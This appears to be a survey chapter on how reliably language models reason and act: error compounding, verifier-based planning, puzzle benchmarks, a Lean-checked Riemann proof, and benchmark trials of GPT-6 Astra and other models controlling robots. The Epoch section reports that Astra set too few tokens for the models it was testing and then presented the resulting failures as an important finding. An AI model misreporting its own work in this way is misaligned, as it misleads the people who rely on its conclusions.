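Sutton's point about learning during use is harder to answer. If a robot's parameters stay fixed after training, it may drop the same cup in the same way tomorrow. Goldberg's data flywheel corrects such mistakes, but engineers must collect the data and retrain the system. No experiment can settle the philosophical premise that intelligence means achieving goals, but researchers could test the claim that experience will beat imitation. They could take two copies of one policy, give one a thousand more hours of demonstrations and let the other practise for a thousand hours with a reward for success. If Sutton is right, the copy that practised will do better, its lead will grow with more hours, and it will learn new tasks faster.

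## Tests of whether language models reason reliably

LeCun has a further argument against language models, and it would apply even to tasks with no physical side. In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun assumed that each token of an answer has a small, fixed chance of taking the rest off course for good, and concluded that long answers are almost bound to go wrong. The same reasoning applies to the steps of a plan. If each step is right with probability $p$, the probability that all $n$ steps are right is

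$$P = p^n$$

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete 100 steps without error about 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If errors really accumulated this way, nobody could leave a general-purpose model in charge of a robot for a whole day.

### What the formula assumes

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent of one another and that nothing ever corrects them.

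Errors often cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes in half its tasks and gets 98 per cent of steps right in the other half. Its average is still 99 per cent, but it will complete 57 per cent of 100-step tasks, compared with 37 per cent if every task had the same error rate. One error can also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long series of simple lookups and additions, and found that a model made more mistakes when its context contained its earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, while models trained to reason at length before answering mostly avoided it.

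Correction makes a bigger difference. Suppose a check catches a fraction $c$ of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and makes the model try again whenever it finds an error. The share of accepted steps that are right then rises from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

If a check catches nine errors in ten, per-step accuracy rises from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent, and the model completes 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time. For a robot, the check has to come before the damage, because it cannot retry a step after dropping a glass the way a program can delete a faulty line.

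In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied error correction to every move of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so their 20 disks took 1,048,575. They asked a small language model for one move at a time, sampled several answers, and accepted a move once it led the others by a set number of votes. The system made no errors. If errors were independent and uncorrected, 99.9 per cent accuracy per move would give a probability of success that is zero to more than 400 decimal places.

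The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry out a plan, not whether it could find one. Voting also works only while the samples seldom make the same mistake. Independent errors accumulate over a chain of uncorrected steps, but voting can correct them because most samples are unlikely to share the same error.

### School sums and stacked blocks

The best-known sceptical experiments of 2023 and 2024 tested whether models reason at all or only reproduce patterns from their training data.

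In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each and tested more than 20 models. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals, but GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at about 95 per cent.

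A second test lowered scores more. The researchers added remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95 per cent to 63, and that of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell from about 95 to 77.

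The researchers concluded that the models match patterns and do not reason formally. The kiwi result is good evidence of fragility but weaker evidence for that conclusion. School problems rarely contain numbers that pupils should ignore, and Apple did not test whether people fall for the same trick. The newer o1-preview lost only about half as much accuracy as GPT-4o. With 100 questions in each version of the test, chance alone typically moves a score of 90 per cent by about three points, so small differences between versions mean little.

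Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether language models can plan. In *PlanBench* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues gave models problems from Blocksworld, in which a hand must rearrange stacks of blocks into a target pattern, and used a program to check each plan by simulating it. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. The group then replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated words but kept the logic the same. GPT-4 solved almost none of these, though a system that had worked out the logic should still have been able to solve them.

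In September 2024 the group repeated the test with o1-preview. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the renamed ones, but only about 24 per cent of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every standard problem in a fraction of a second. For a task that people can specify this precisely, the specialised module was better and far cheaper.

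### Kambhampati's division of labour

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed that a language model should suggest plans and that separate verifiers should check them. If a verifier finds a fault, the system sends the criticism back to the model, which tries again until every verifier approves or the attempts run out. An approved plan is correct, at least in the respects that the verifiers cover.

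GPT-4's score on Blocksworld rose to 82 per cent when a plan checker reviewed its plans for up to 15 rounds, but it reached only about 10 per cent on the renamed version. A checker can reject bad plans, but it cannot ensure that the model generates a good one.

A companion study by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found that GPT-4's results got worse when it checked its own answers, partly because it rejected correct ones. A sound external checker produced large gains. Most of those gains remained when the checker gave no explanation and the system just asked GPT-4 again, so much of the benefit came from stopping at a correct answer. This finding also matters for formal proofs, where a checker may either guide the search or only certify its result.

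### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 another Apple team, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used four puzzles to test models trained to reason at length. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, a version of Blocksworld, a game of jumping checkers, and a river crossing in which a small boat carries pairs of people who may not mix freely. The researchers could make each puzzle harder in small steps, and simulators checked every move.

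"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary language models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, while reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help.

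Alex Lawsen published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), within days and listed the model Claude Opus as an author. He later described it as a joke that had spread further than he intended. The reply contained errors of its own, but two of its objections deserve an answer.

- **Output limits.** The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, 15 disks would require about 330,000. Asked for a program that prints the moves instead, models succeeded at that size.
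- **Unsolvable puzzles.** With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the river crossing has no solution. Apple scored these attempts as failures.

The objection that some of the puzzles were unsolvable is correct. Output limits explain less, because the models were already failing at the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

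Apple had therefore found a real weakness in how models carry out long procedures without running code, but the other weakness it reported came from a faulty test. Neither finding established a general limit on reasoning. Five months later, the million-move result showed that a simple voting scheme could remove the real weakness on Apple's own puzzle. A short program does the same with less computation, provided the model can run it.

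### Games with unknown rules

All four Apple puzzles appear in textbooks, so success on them could have come from memory. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, avoids this problem by using new turn-based games. The player receives no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. About 500 members of the public provided a human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions needed.

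The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At low reasoning effort, the gap was even wider, at 17.5 per cent against 98.0. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the settings do not specifically target this benchmark.

The standard setup's score allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter's score comes closer to measuring the product that customers use. Software around the model added 37 percentage points, but it only manages memory and has no knowledge of the games. For robot builders, this supports the view that models need other components, but not that those components must be specialised for the task.

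In another trial, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat, predicting the patrols, and comparing predictions with what happened. Each program had one job, like a module in a classical robot, but no engineer had designed it, which further complicates the argument over modules.

ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The games in its test are deterministic and have fixed goals, whereas a kitchen is less predictable and less orderly. The result does refute the broad claim that language models fail on problems unlike their training data. It does not show how well they reason about physical scenes, and finding that out requires robot trials.

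### The Riemann hypothesis and its checker

Mathematics offers the clearest case of a model working with a verifier. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that forecasters had not expected to be settled for years. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. One error per million lines would leave 17 errors, any of which could invalidate the proof. According to the compounding formula, a model could not produce a proof this long unless something corrected its errors.

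A kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what people take it to mean, so volunteers had to check that separately. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The volunteers put that statement in its own file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

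Checking the proof was quicker than understanding it, so mathematicians were certain of a result they could not yet explain. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent kernel accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. As of 22 November, the guide had reduced the result to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but had proved none of them outright.

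### Did Lean guide the search?

Lean's certificate shows that a verifier can make a model's output trustworthy. The case for modules would be stronger if Lean had also helped Claude find the proof.

The available accounts credit the main ideas to sources other than Lean. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. Lean can reject a line and show where it fails, but it cannot determine which of two unproved ideas is worth another month of work.

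Lean probably guided the work at a smaller scale, since it is hard to see how anyone could produce 17 million lines that compile without using its error messages to repair them. The Riemann proof alone doesn't show how much Alpöge, Claude and Lean each contributed. To measure Lean's contribution, researchers would have to run the same search with and without it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, an earlier system, had close guidance from Lean. It searched for proofs directly in Lean, and each proof that the kernel accepted became training material for the next attempts. In July 2024, it and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and reached the silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

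A year later, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six new problems in ordinary language within the contest's four and a half hours, and human graders gave it a gold-medal score. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score, and neither model relied on Lean. The comparison with the previous year is rough because the models had improved and the problems had changed, but it shows that models could reason at that level without a formal checker.

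Later results support the same conclusion. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with definite answers. The benchmark scores the final answer, so no proof checker corrects the model while it works. New results also do not always need months of expert guidance. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt.

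Yet a checker used in training can influence a model even when the finished system doesn't include one. DeepSeek published the training method of its R1 model in January 2025. During reinforcement learning, it used simple rules to compare R1's answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions and reward the correct ones. R1 can then solve a new problem without a checker.

This suggests that progress should come fastest where results can be tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". Many robot tasks fall partly outside that category. A camera may confirm that a cup is in the sink, but no program can certify from the image that the cup is clean, and each physical attempt takes time. Kambhampati's design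 has the same limit, since it guarantees only what its verifiers can check.

### Peak ability and dependable performance

A model that fails 99 times has still proved a theorem if the proof checker Lean accepts its hundredth attempt. In office work and robotics, the first attempt usually has to work, and there is often no similar checker to reject a bad one.

A cybersecurity benchmark in OpenAI's launch announcement measures the difference. SRE-Bench asks models to work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9 and 68.7 per cent. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, Sol should have reached about 96 per cent within four:

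$$1 - (1 - 0.559)^4 \approx 0.96$$

It fell far short because it tended to fail the same tasks again. Repeated attempts help with random errors but do little when the model lacks the skill, and they help only if someone can tell which of the four answers is right.

Models' dependability also varies with the difficulty of the task. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, had models play Slay the Spire, a card game in which each run requires a long series of decisions. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Astra won 98 per cent of runs at the easiest setting and 17 per cent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. The 98 per cent score is evidence against the idea that models inevitably fail at long tasks. A player can make many small mistakes at the easiest setting and still win, but only a few at the hardest, so the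 same model looks more dependable when it has more room for error.

A model can also be better at some skills than others. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on mathematics in Epoch's index of benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Astra scored 40.9 per cent on OpenAI's internal data-science tasks, less than half its FrontierMath score.

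### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI also tried to measure dependable performance directly, by giving models its staff's work. The October 2026 round used 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that six models received about as much background as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders then judged the results by the standards Epoch sets for its staff.

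In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 per cent of the required points. They stress that such a score still means failure, because a manager would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back. The missing points may also be the hardest, so the score does not mean that the models were 65 per cent of the way to replacing a researcher.

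In a pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This conclusion would have been wrong even if every later step had been flawless. There is no checker like Lean for whether an experiment measures what it should.

A November round with newer versions of both leaders had a similar outcome. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, and none met the employee standard.

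The test is limited because it covers only a few tasks from one organisation and relies on a human grader to interpret the standard. It also forbids any help, which makes it stricter than most offices, where a colleague would have noticed the token limit. But the results fit the experience of Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that the model is often expert but still uneven, though no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. If that is right, the 2024 errors caused by irrelevant details about kiwis are a poor guide to how current models fail. The remaining failures are more often errors of judgement, which are harder for an automatic verifier to catch.

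Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

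## Trials of general-purpose models controlling robots directly

On-screen tests cannot show whether a model has physical skill, since a model may identify the right cup and then knock it over. In 2026, several groups gave general-purpose models direct control of robots. The results changed a great deal between July and November, partly because the models improved and partly because researchers found better ways to connect them to the robots.

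### One turn of the control loop

Zhang and colleagues built a typical loop for their RoboDojo trials. For example, a simulated two-armed robot might have to put a cup in a sink.

1. The harness sends the model the instruction and three colour images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist. It adds the measured position, orientation and opening of both grippers.
2. The model replies with a single command, which sets a target for one or both grippers: a position in metres, an orientation in degrees and how far the jaws should open.
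3. Conventional software checks the target. If the arm cannot reach it, the model receives an error message and the arm stays still. Otherwise a geometric planner works out a path for the joints, and the arm follows it.
4. The harness sends new images and reports how far the gripper ended up from its target, and the model chooses its next command.

The loop repeats until the simulator registers success, the model gives up, or the attempt reaches its limit on decisions (100) or on movement.

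The model receives no depth measurements or object coordinates, so it must use flat images to estimate how far away the cup is. Zhang and colleagues also left out ready-made commands such as "pick" and "place", which would have done part of the task for the model. The planner does not guarantee that the arm will avoid hitting the tap on the way.

### Results before Astra

Anthropic's first robot experiments mostly tested programming. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers, none of them a robotics expert, split into two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. In a second phase, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same work without a human partner. Claude took under ten minutes to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, while the faster team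 had taken 181 minutes. It then failed to fetch the ball. The robot got behind the ball, but Claude controlled it too crudely to knock the ball back to the start.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested direct control of a simulated arm on LIBERO, a benchmark with 40 kitchen-style tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The simulator paused while each model worked out its next move. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5 per cent. Newer models generally got further through a task before failing, but the success rate hardly reflected this.

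On ten of the tasks, Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move across the wrist-camera image to identify the object at any point and its distance. With the cursor, the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, rose from 6 to 32 per cent. The low scores therefore reflected the connection to the robot as well as the model's ability.

### Astra on RoboDojo

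Two months later, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra 50 times on each RoboDojo task, for a total of 2,100 trials. Its success rate was 22.48 per cent, compared with 19.34 per cent for DM0.5, the best of the public policies. The harness alone cannot explain Astra's score, because DeepSeek-Flash reached only 1.92 per cent with the same harness in a shorter run of 420 trials, little more than GPT-5.5's 0.88 per cent.

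RoboDojo weights its five task categories equally. Astra scored far higher than DM0.5 on open-ended instructions (31.0 per cent against 2.1) and generalisation (30.5 against 11.0), but lower on memory (38.7 against 47.4), long tasks (8.3 against 19.5) and precision (4.0 against 16.8). Without the open-ended category, DM0.5 would lead with an average of 23.7 per cent against 20.4, so Astra's first place depends on the weight given to open-ended instructions.

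The contrast is sharper in single tasks. The table gives success rates for Astra and for whichever public policy did best.

| Task | Astra (%) | Best public policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60.0 | 0.7 |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60.0 | 4.7 |
| Align blocks | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Complete an equation | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Stack blocks as instructed | 40.0 | 2.7 |
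| Pour balls into a vase | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Build a tower | 2.0 | 78.7 |
| Play noughts and crosses | 0.0 | 58.7 |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0.0 | 59.3 |
| Add a matching mahjong tile to a row | 0.0 | 90.0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a split between tasks that need understanding and tasks that need precision, dynamic control or coordination of both arms. Astra's failures at games fit that description, because it could pick out the correct mahjong tile but still fail to get it into the row. In one attempt at the tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

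Astra also did well at some physical tasks, such as pushing a block into place and folding clothes. On folding clothes it scored 76.4 out of 100 (partial credit included), against 57.5 for the best of four leading policies. Astra probably copes with contact when an error of a centimetre does little harm, and fails when the same error knocks something over or leaves a tube outside its hole.

The comparison with the public policies is not entirely even. Each of Astra's prompts included a recipe from the RoboDojo wiki, which described the task and its scoring stages but gave no sequence of actions. The policies never received that text, and Zhang and colleagues took the policies' results from the leaderboard rather than rerunning them. However, the interface may have held Astra back, because it could not express continuous contact, and precise work is harder without depth information. No one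 outside OpenAI can rule out that Astra's training data included material about the benchmark.

But memorised movements could hardly explain all of Astra's successes. Zhang and colleagues chose eight layouts of a pick-up task that Astra normally solved and then interfered with the robot. Astra still solved all eight when they turned the camera images upside down, and three of the eight when they shifted every movement by a random amount averaging 10 cm. In one run with reversed coordinates, Astra's output included a note that it had confused forward and back, and it then corrected its movements and lifted the scissors. Eight attempts per condition are too few to give reliable success rates, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a trained policy in the same way.

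They also had Astra write a program to play a simulated piano with two robot hands. The program set 45 joint positions 20 times a second, and Astra revised it after each practice run. By the 33rd run, its two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" scored 0.90 out of 1 for accuracy, slightly above the 0.89 of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A Chopin excerpt reached only 0.60 after 150 runs. Astra can evidently produce fast, coordinated movement in some cases if it has time to practise and does not have to choose each movement as it happens.

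### Other models and other benchmarks

Models from other companies show the same profile. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected four general-purpose models to RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark, through a shared harness. The benchmark awards points for each completed stage of a task, so its scores, which run from 0 to 1, are not success rates. The last row of the table shows Paimon, the trained policy that ranks first.

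| Controller | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Paimon (trained policy) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The overall score also includes a test of robustness to changes such as poor lighting. All four general-purpose models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they repeatedly failed to grip the rim and ran out of steps. Gemini ran with less reasoning effort than the others, which may have lowered its score. Two trained policies ranked above every general-purpose model on this benchmark, so Astra's lead on RoboDojo does not extend to every set of tasks.

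In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on five existing benchmarks. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, it succeeded in 76.0 per cent of attempts, 9.2 percentage points more than the best of the trained policies in their comparison. It reached 83.5 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the scenes and instructions of the LIBERO tasks that earlier models had failed in July. Astra made only ten attempts at each task, and these results are not zero-shot because the prompt contained a demonstration. Without one, it still succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts at five of the harder LIBERO-Plus tasks.

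Astra did much worse on a benchmark for a humanoid robot with jointed fingers, succeeding in 19 per cent of attempts, compared with a reported 60.5 per cent for the best trained policy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that controlling hands with more moving parts requires more than general reasoning and feedback, but they did not test this explanation.

They also sorted all 164 tasks by what each requires. Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at tasks that demand understanding and 36 per cent at those that demand precision. Much of that gap comes from the mix of benchmarks, since the precision group includes 480 attempts with the humanoid hands and the understanding group includes none. Leaving out the hands raises the precision figure to 51 per cent and narrows the gap from 37 points to 22.

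Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-GeoMotion to isolate physical difficulty. Its instructions are easy to understand, but success depends on geometry. In one task the robot must turn a long bar so that it fits through a narrow opening, and in another it must slide a book upright into a slot. Astra completed 4 of the 36 scenes (11.1 per cent). In the bar task it gripped the bar correctly but could not rotate and move it at the same time, so the bar got stuck.

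### Demonstrations, depth and touch

The studies had different results on whether a demonstration in the prompt helps. Astra's success rate on LIBERO-GeoMotion rose from 11.1 to 50 per cent with one. On RoboDojo, Zhang and colleagues found that Astra's success rate was lower with a demonstration. Across 340 matched attempts, it was 22.9 per cent without a demonstration, 17.9 per cent with images and gripper positions from another layout, and 12.9 per cent with a text description.

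One possible reason is that the harnesses express movement differently. Zhou and colleagues asked for movements relative to the gripper's current position, so a movement copied from a demonstration may still be roughly right when the cup has moved. Zhang and colleagues asked for absolute positions, so a copied position would send the gripper to where the cup used to be. Neither group tested this explanation, and their tasks also differed.

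Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of depth information on four LIBERO-Plus tasks, with 40 attempts in each condition. Astra succeeded in 47.5 per cent of attempts with colour images alone, 60 per cent when it also received the position and optics of the cameras, and 67.5 per cent with an exact depth map from the simulator. With so few attempts, chance may account for part of the difference. Berman and colleagues had found that depth maps made almost no difference to the models available in July, so an added component may help only models that can use the information it supplies.

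The touch experiment is relevant to Brooks's argument that robots cannot learn dexterity from vision alone. Astra made 100 attempts in each condition on five simulated tasks that depend on contact, such as plugging in an HDMI cable. It succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts with cameras alone and 16 per cent with touch alone. Adding images from the touch sensors raised the success rate with cameras to 30 per cent, and giving the same forces as numbers raised it to 50 per cent. When the numbers showed that a plug was blocked, Astra backed off, corrected its position and tried again.

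These figures support Brooks's view that touch provides information that cameras miss. They count against his stronger claim that a robot needs a new way of learning from touch, because Astra used the readings without being trained to. However, the sensors were simulated, and half the attempts still failed.

### How much of the weakness lay in the harness

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of Astra's reported weakness came from its connection to the robot. They started with the harness Zhang and colleagues had used and made changes one after another, keeping those that helped. To limit the expense, they tested each version on 111 attempts covering all 42 RoboDojo tasks. The scores in the table count partial credit, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

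| Version | Score (out of 100) | Success rate (%) | Cost per attempt ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 29.7 | 22.5 | not reported |
| Keep all earlier images | 34.7 | 27.1 | 3.76 |
| Stop each motion after 20 steps | 38.0 | 31.0 | 4.94 |
| Add grip readings | 39.8 | 33.3 | 5.51 |
| Add estimated depth | 42.4 | 35.4 | 7.74 |
| Allow code and remove the decision limit | 50.3 | 43.3 | 12.53 |

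The success rate in the first row comes from the full 2,100 trials. Wang and colleagues tested each version only once, so differences of a point or two mean little, but a rise of more than 20 points is hard to attribute to chance.

The first two changes account for 8.3 of those points and added no sensor or module. The original harness kept only the two most recent sets of images, while the new one kept them all, so Astra could use earlier images of an object that the arm now blocked from view. The new harness also stopped each motion after about 0.8 seconds, which gave Astra more chances to correct a mistake. Some of Astra's apparent clumsiness had come from the motion planner, a conventional module. Wang and colleagues had noticed that it occasionally produced a wild swing, which the original harness completed before sending new images. With the shorter motions, the score for precision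 tasks rose from 9.4 to 25.0, close to the 24.8 that DM0.5 had achieved in the full evaluation.

The later changes did add components. A separate learned network called Depth Pro estimated the distance to every point in each colour image. Its estimates were wrong by tens of centimetres, but it usually ordered points correctly from near to far. The gripper closed on nothing 16 times over the same 42 attempts, down from 41.

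In the last step, Astra could write and run its own code. Wang and colleagues examined 132 of its programs, and 123 of them dealt with geometry. A typical program traced a line from a point in the image through the camera and calculated where it met the table. On one layout of the tube-rack task, which Astra had failed in all 50 of its original attempts, it placed every tube.

That step also removed the limit of 100 decisions, so the code alone does not account for the 7.9-point gain. An earlier variant suggests that the limit mattered. When Wang and colleagues let Astra order up to four movements in one decision, the score rose from 38.0 to 42.0, mostly because fewer attempts ran out of decisions. On the tube layout, though, Astra needed fewer decisions with code than without it, so the gain there must have come from better aim.

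The improvements were expensive, with the cost of an attempt more than tripling between the second row of the table and the last. These figures are lower bounds. The harness resends the whole history at every decision, so each extra image or line of code adds to the cost of every later turn.

Some components added expense without improving the result. Wang and colleagues tried a network that proposes ways to grip each object. They presented its proposals in four ways, but none made Astra's grasps more reliable or raised its score. This is surprising because Huang and colleagues had attributed most manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how to handle objects, and found that written advice helped with lifting a pot. Named skills such as "pick" and "handover" did not help either, and demonstrations had no clear effect.

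Wang and colleagues showed that the first RoboDojo results understated what Astra could do, but their best version relies on a specialised depth network and on geometry code that Astra wrote as it went along, in addition to cameras and a planner. It still failed in more than half its attempts. Most of the remaining failures had causes specific to one task. In the mahjong task, for instance, one arm cannot both flip the tile and put it down, and Astra never passed the tile to the other arm without a demonstration. After seeing one, it passed the tile across but then knocked over the row.

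### On real robots

Nearly all of these trials took place in simulation, where a bad movement does no physical damage. The few trials on real robots vary widely in difficulty.

In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on a narrow task, pressing a lift button with a wheeled robot that it controlled by writing programs. In simulation it succeeded every time, taking about 17 minutes on average. Files describing the robot's exact geometry and cameras reduced this to about seven minutes, and a detailed record of one successful run reduced it to just over five. A description of the robot in words did not speed it up. In 12 trials on a real robot, the geometry files and the record from simulation each cut the average time by about half. Touching the real button counted as success because it was too stiff to press reliably.

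Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on five tasks with a real two-armed robot, five times each. Without a demonstration, Astra succeeded in 10 of the 25 attempts. It put a block in a bowl every time, but never picked up a mango that was too long for the gripper and had a peach beside it. The gripper had to turn and approach at an angle, but Astra often lowered it straight down. In another task, it turned the wrist to the joint's limit and could not finish the movement. It also once knocked over the shelf it was supposed to rearrange. With one demonstration, it succeeded in 20 of 25 attempts, including three of the five with the mango. Five attempts per task are too few for precise success rates, but results improved on every task except the block task.

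Zhang and colleagues had to stop their real-robot tests after Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Of the 33 trials they kept records of, across 12 tasks, only one, stacking bowls, fully succeeded. These trials are not a fair sample because they come from around the time of the safety stop. OpenWAM-α, a trained policy, completed 24.4 per cent of attempts on RoboDojo's full set of 18 real-robot tasks. Astra has not completed that set, so it ranks first on RoboDojo only in simulation.

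## Experiments on scaling robot training data and model size

GPT-6 Astra usually interpreted its tasks correctly and failed mainly when the gripper had to be accurate. The usual remedy is to train a policy on robot data, and several groups have measured the effect of making the dataset or the model much larger. A policy can improve in breadth (coping with new rooms, objects and tasks), precision (coping with tighter tolerances) or reliability (failing less often at a job it already performs). Adding 10,000 hours of data may greatly improve one of these while barely changing another.

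### How the action part learns

In a VLA, the vision-language model, known as the backbone, feeds an action part that produces the movements. The action part often learns by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, give a compact version. Training takes a short run of commands $A$ from a demonstration and a block of random numbers $\epsilon$ of the same size, and blends them:

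$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstrated movement. The network $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the value of $\tau$, the robot's state $s$ and the backbone's features $Z$. It has to guess the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration, and the loss is its average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau \mid Z, s) - (A - \epsilon) \big\|^2$$

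Suppose a demonstrator moved the gripper 3 cm to the right and the random number was −1. Halfway along, the blend is 1, and the correct answer is +4. When the finished policy controls a robot, it starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in a few steps. With five equal steps, it would go from −1 to −0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 and 3. As with diffusion, different starting noise can lead to different movements.

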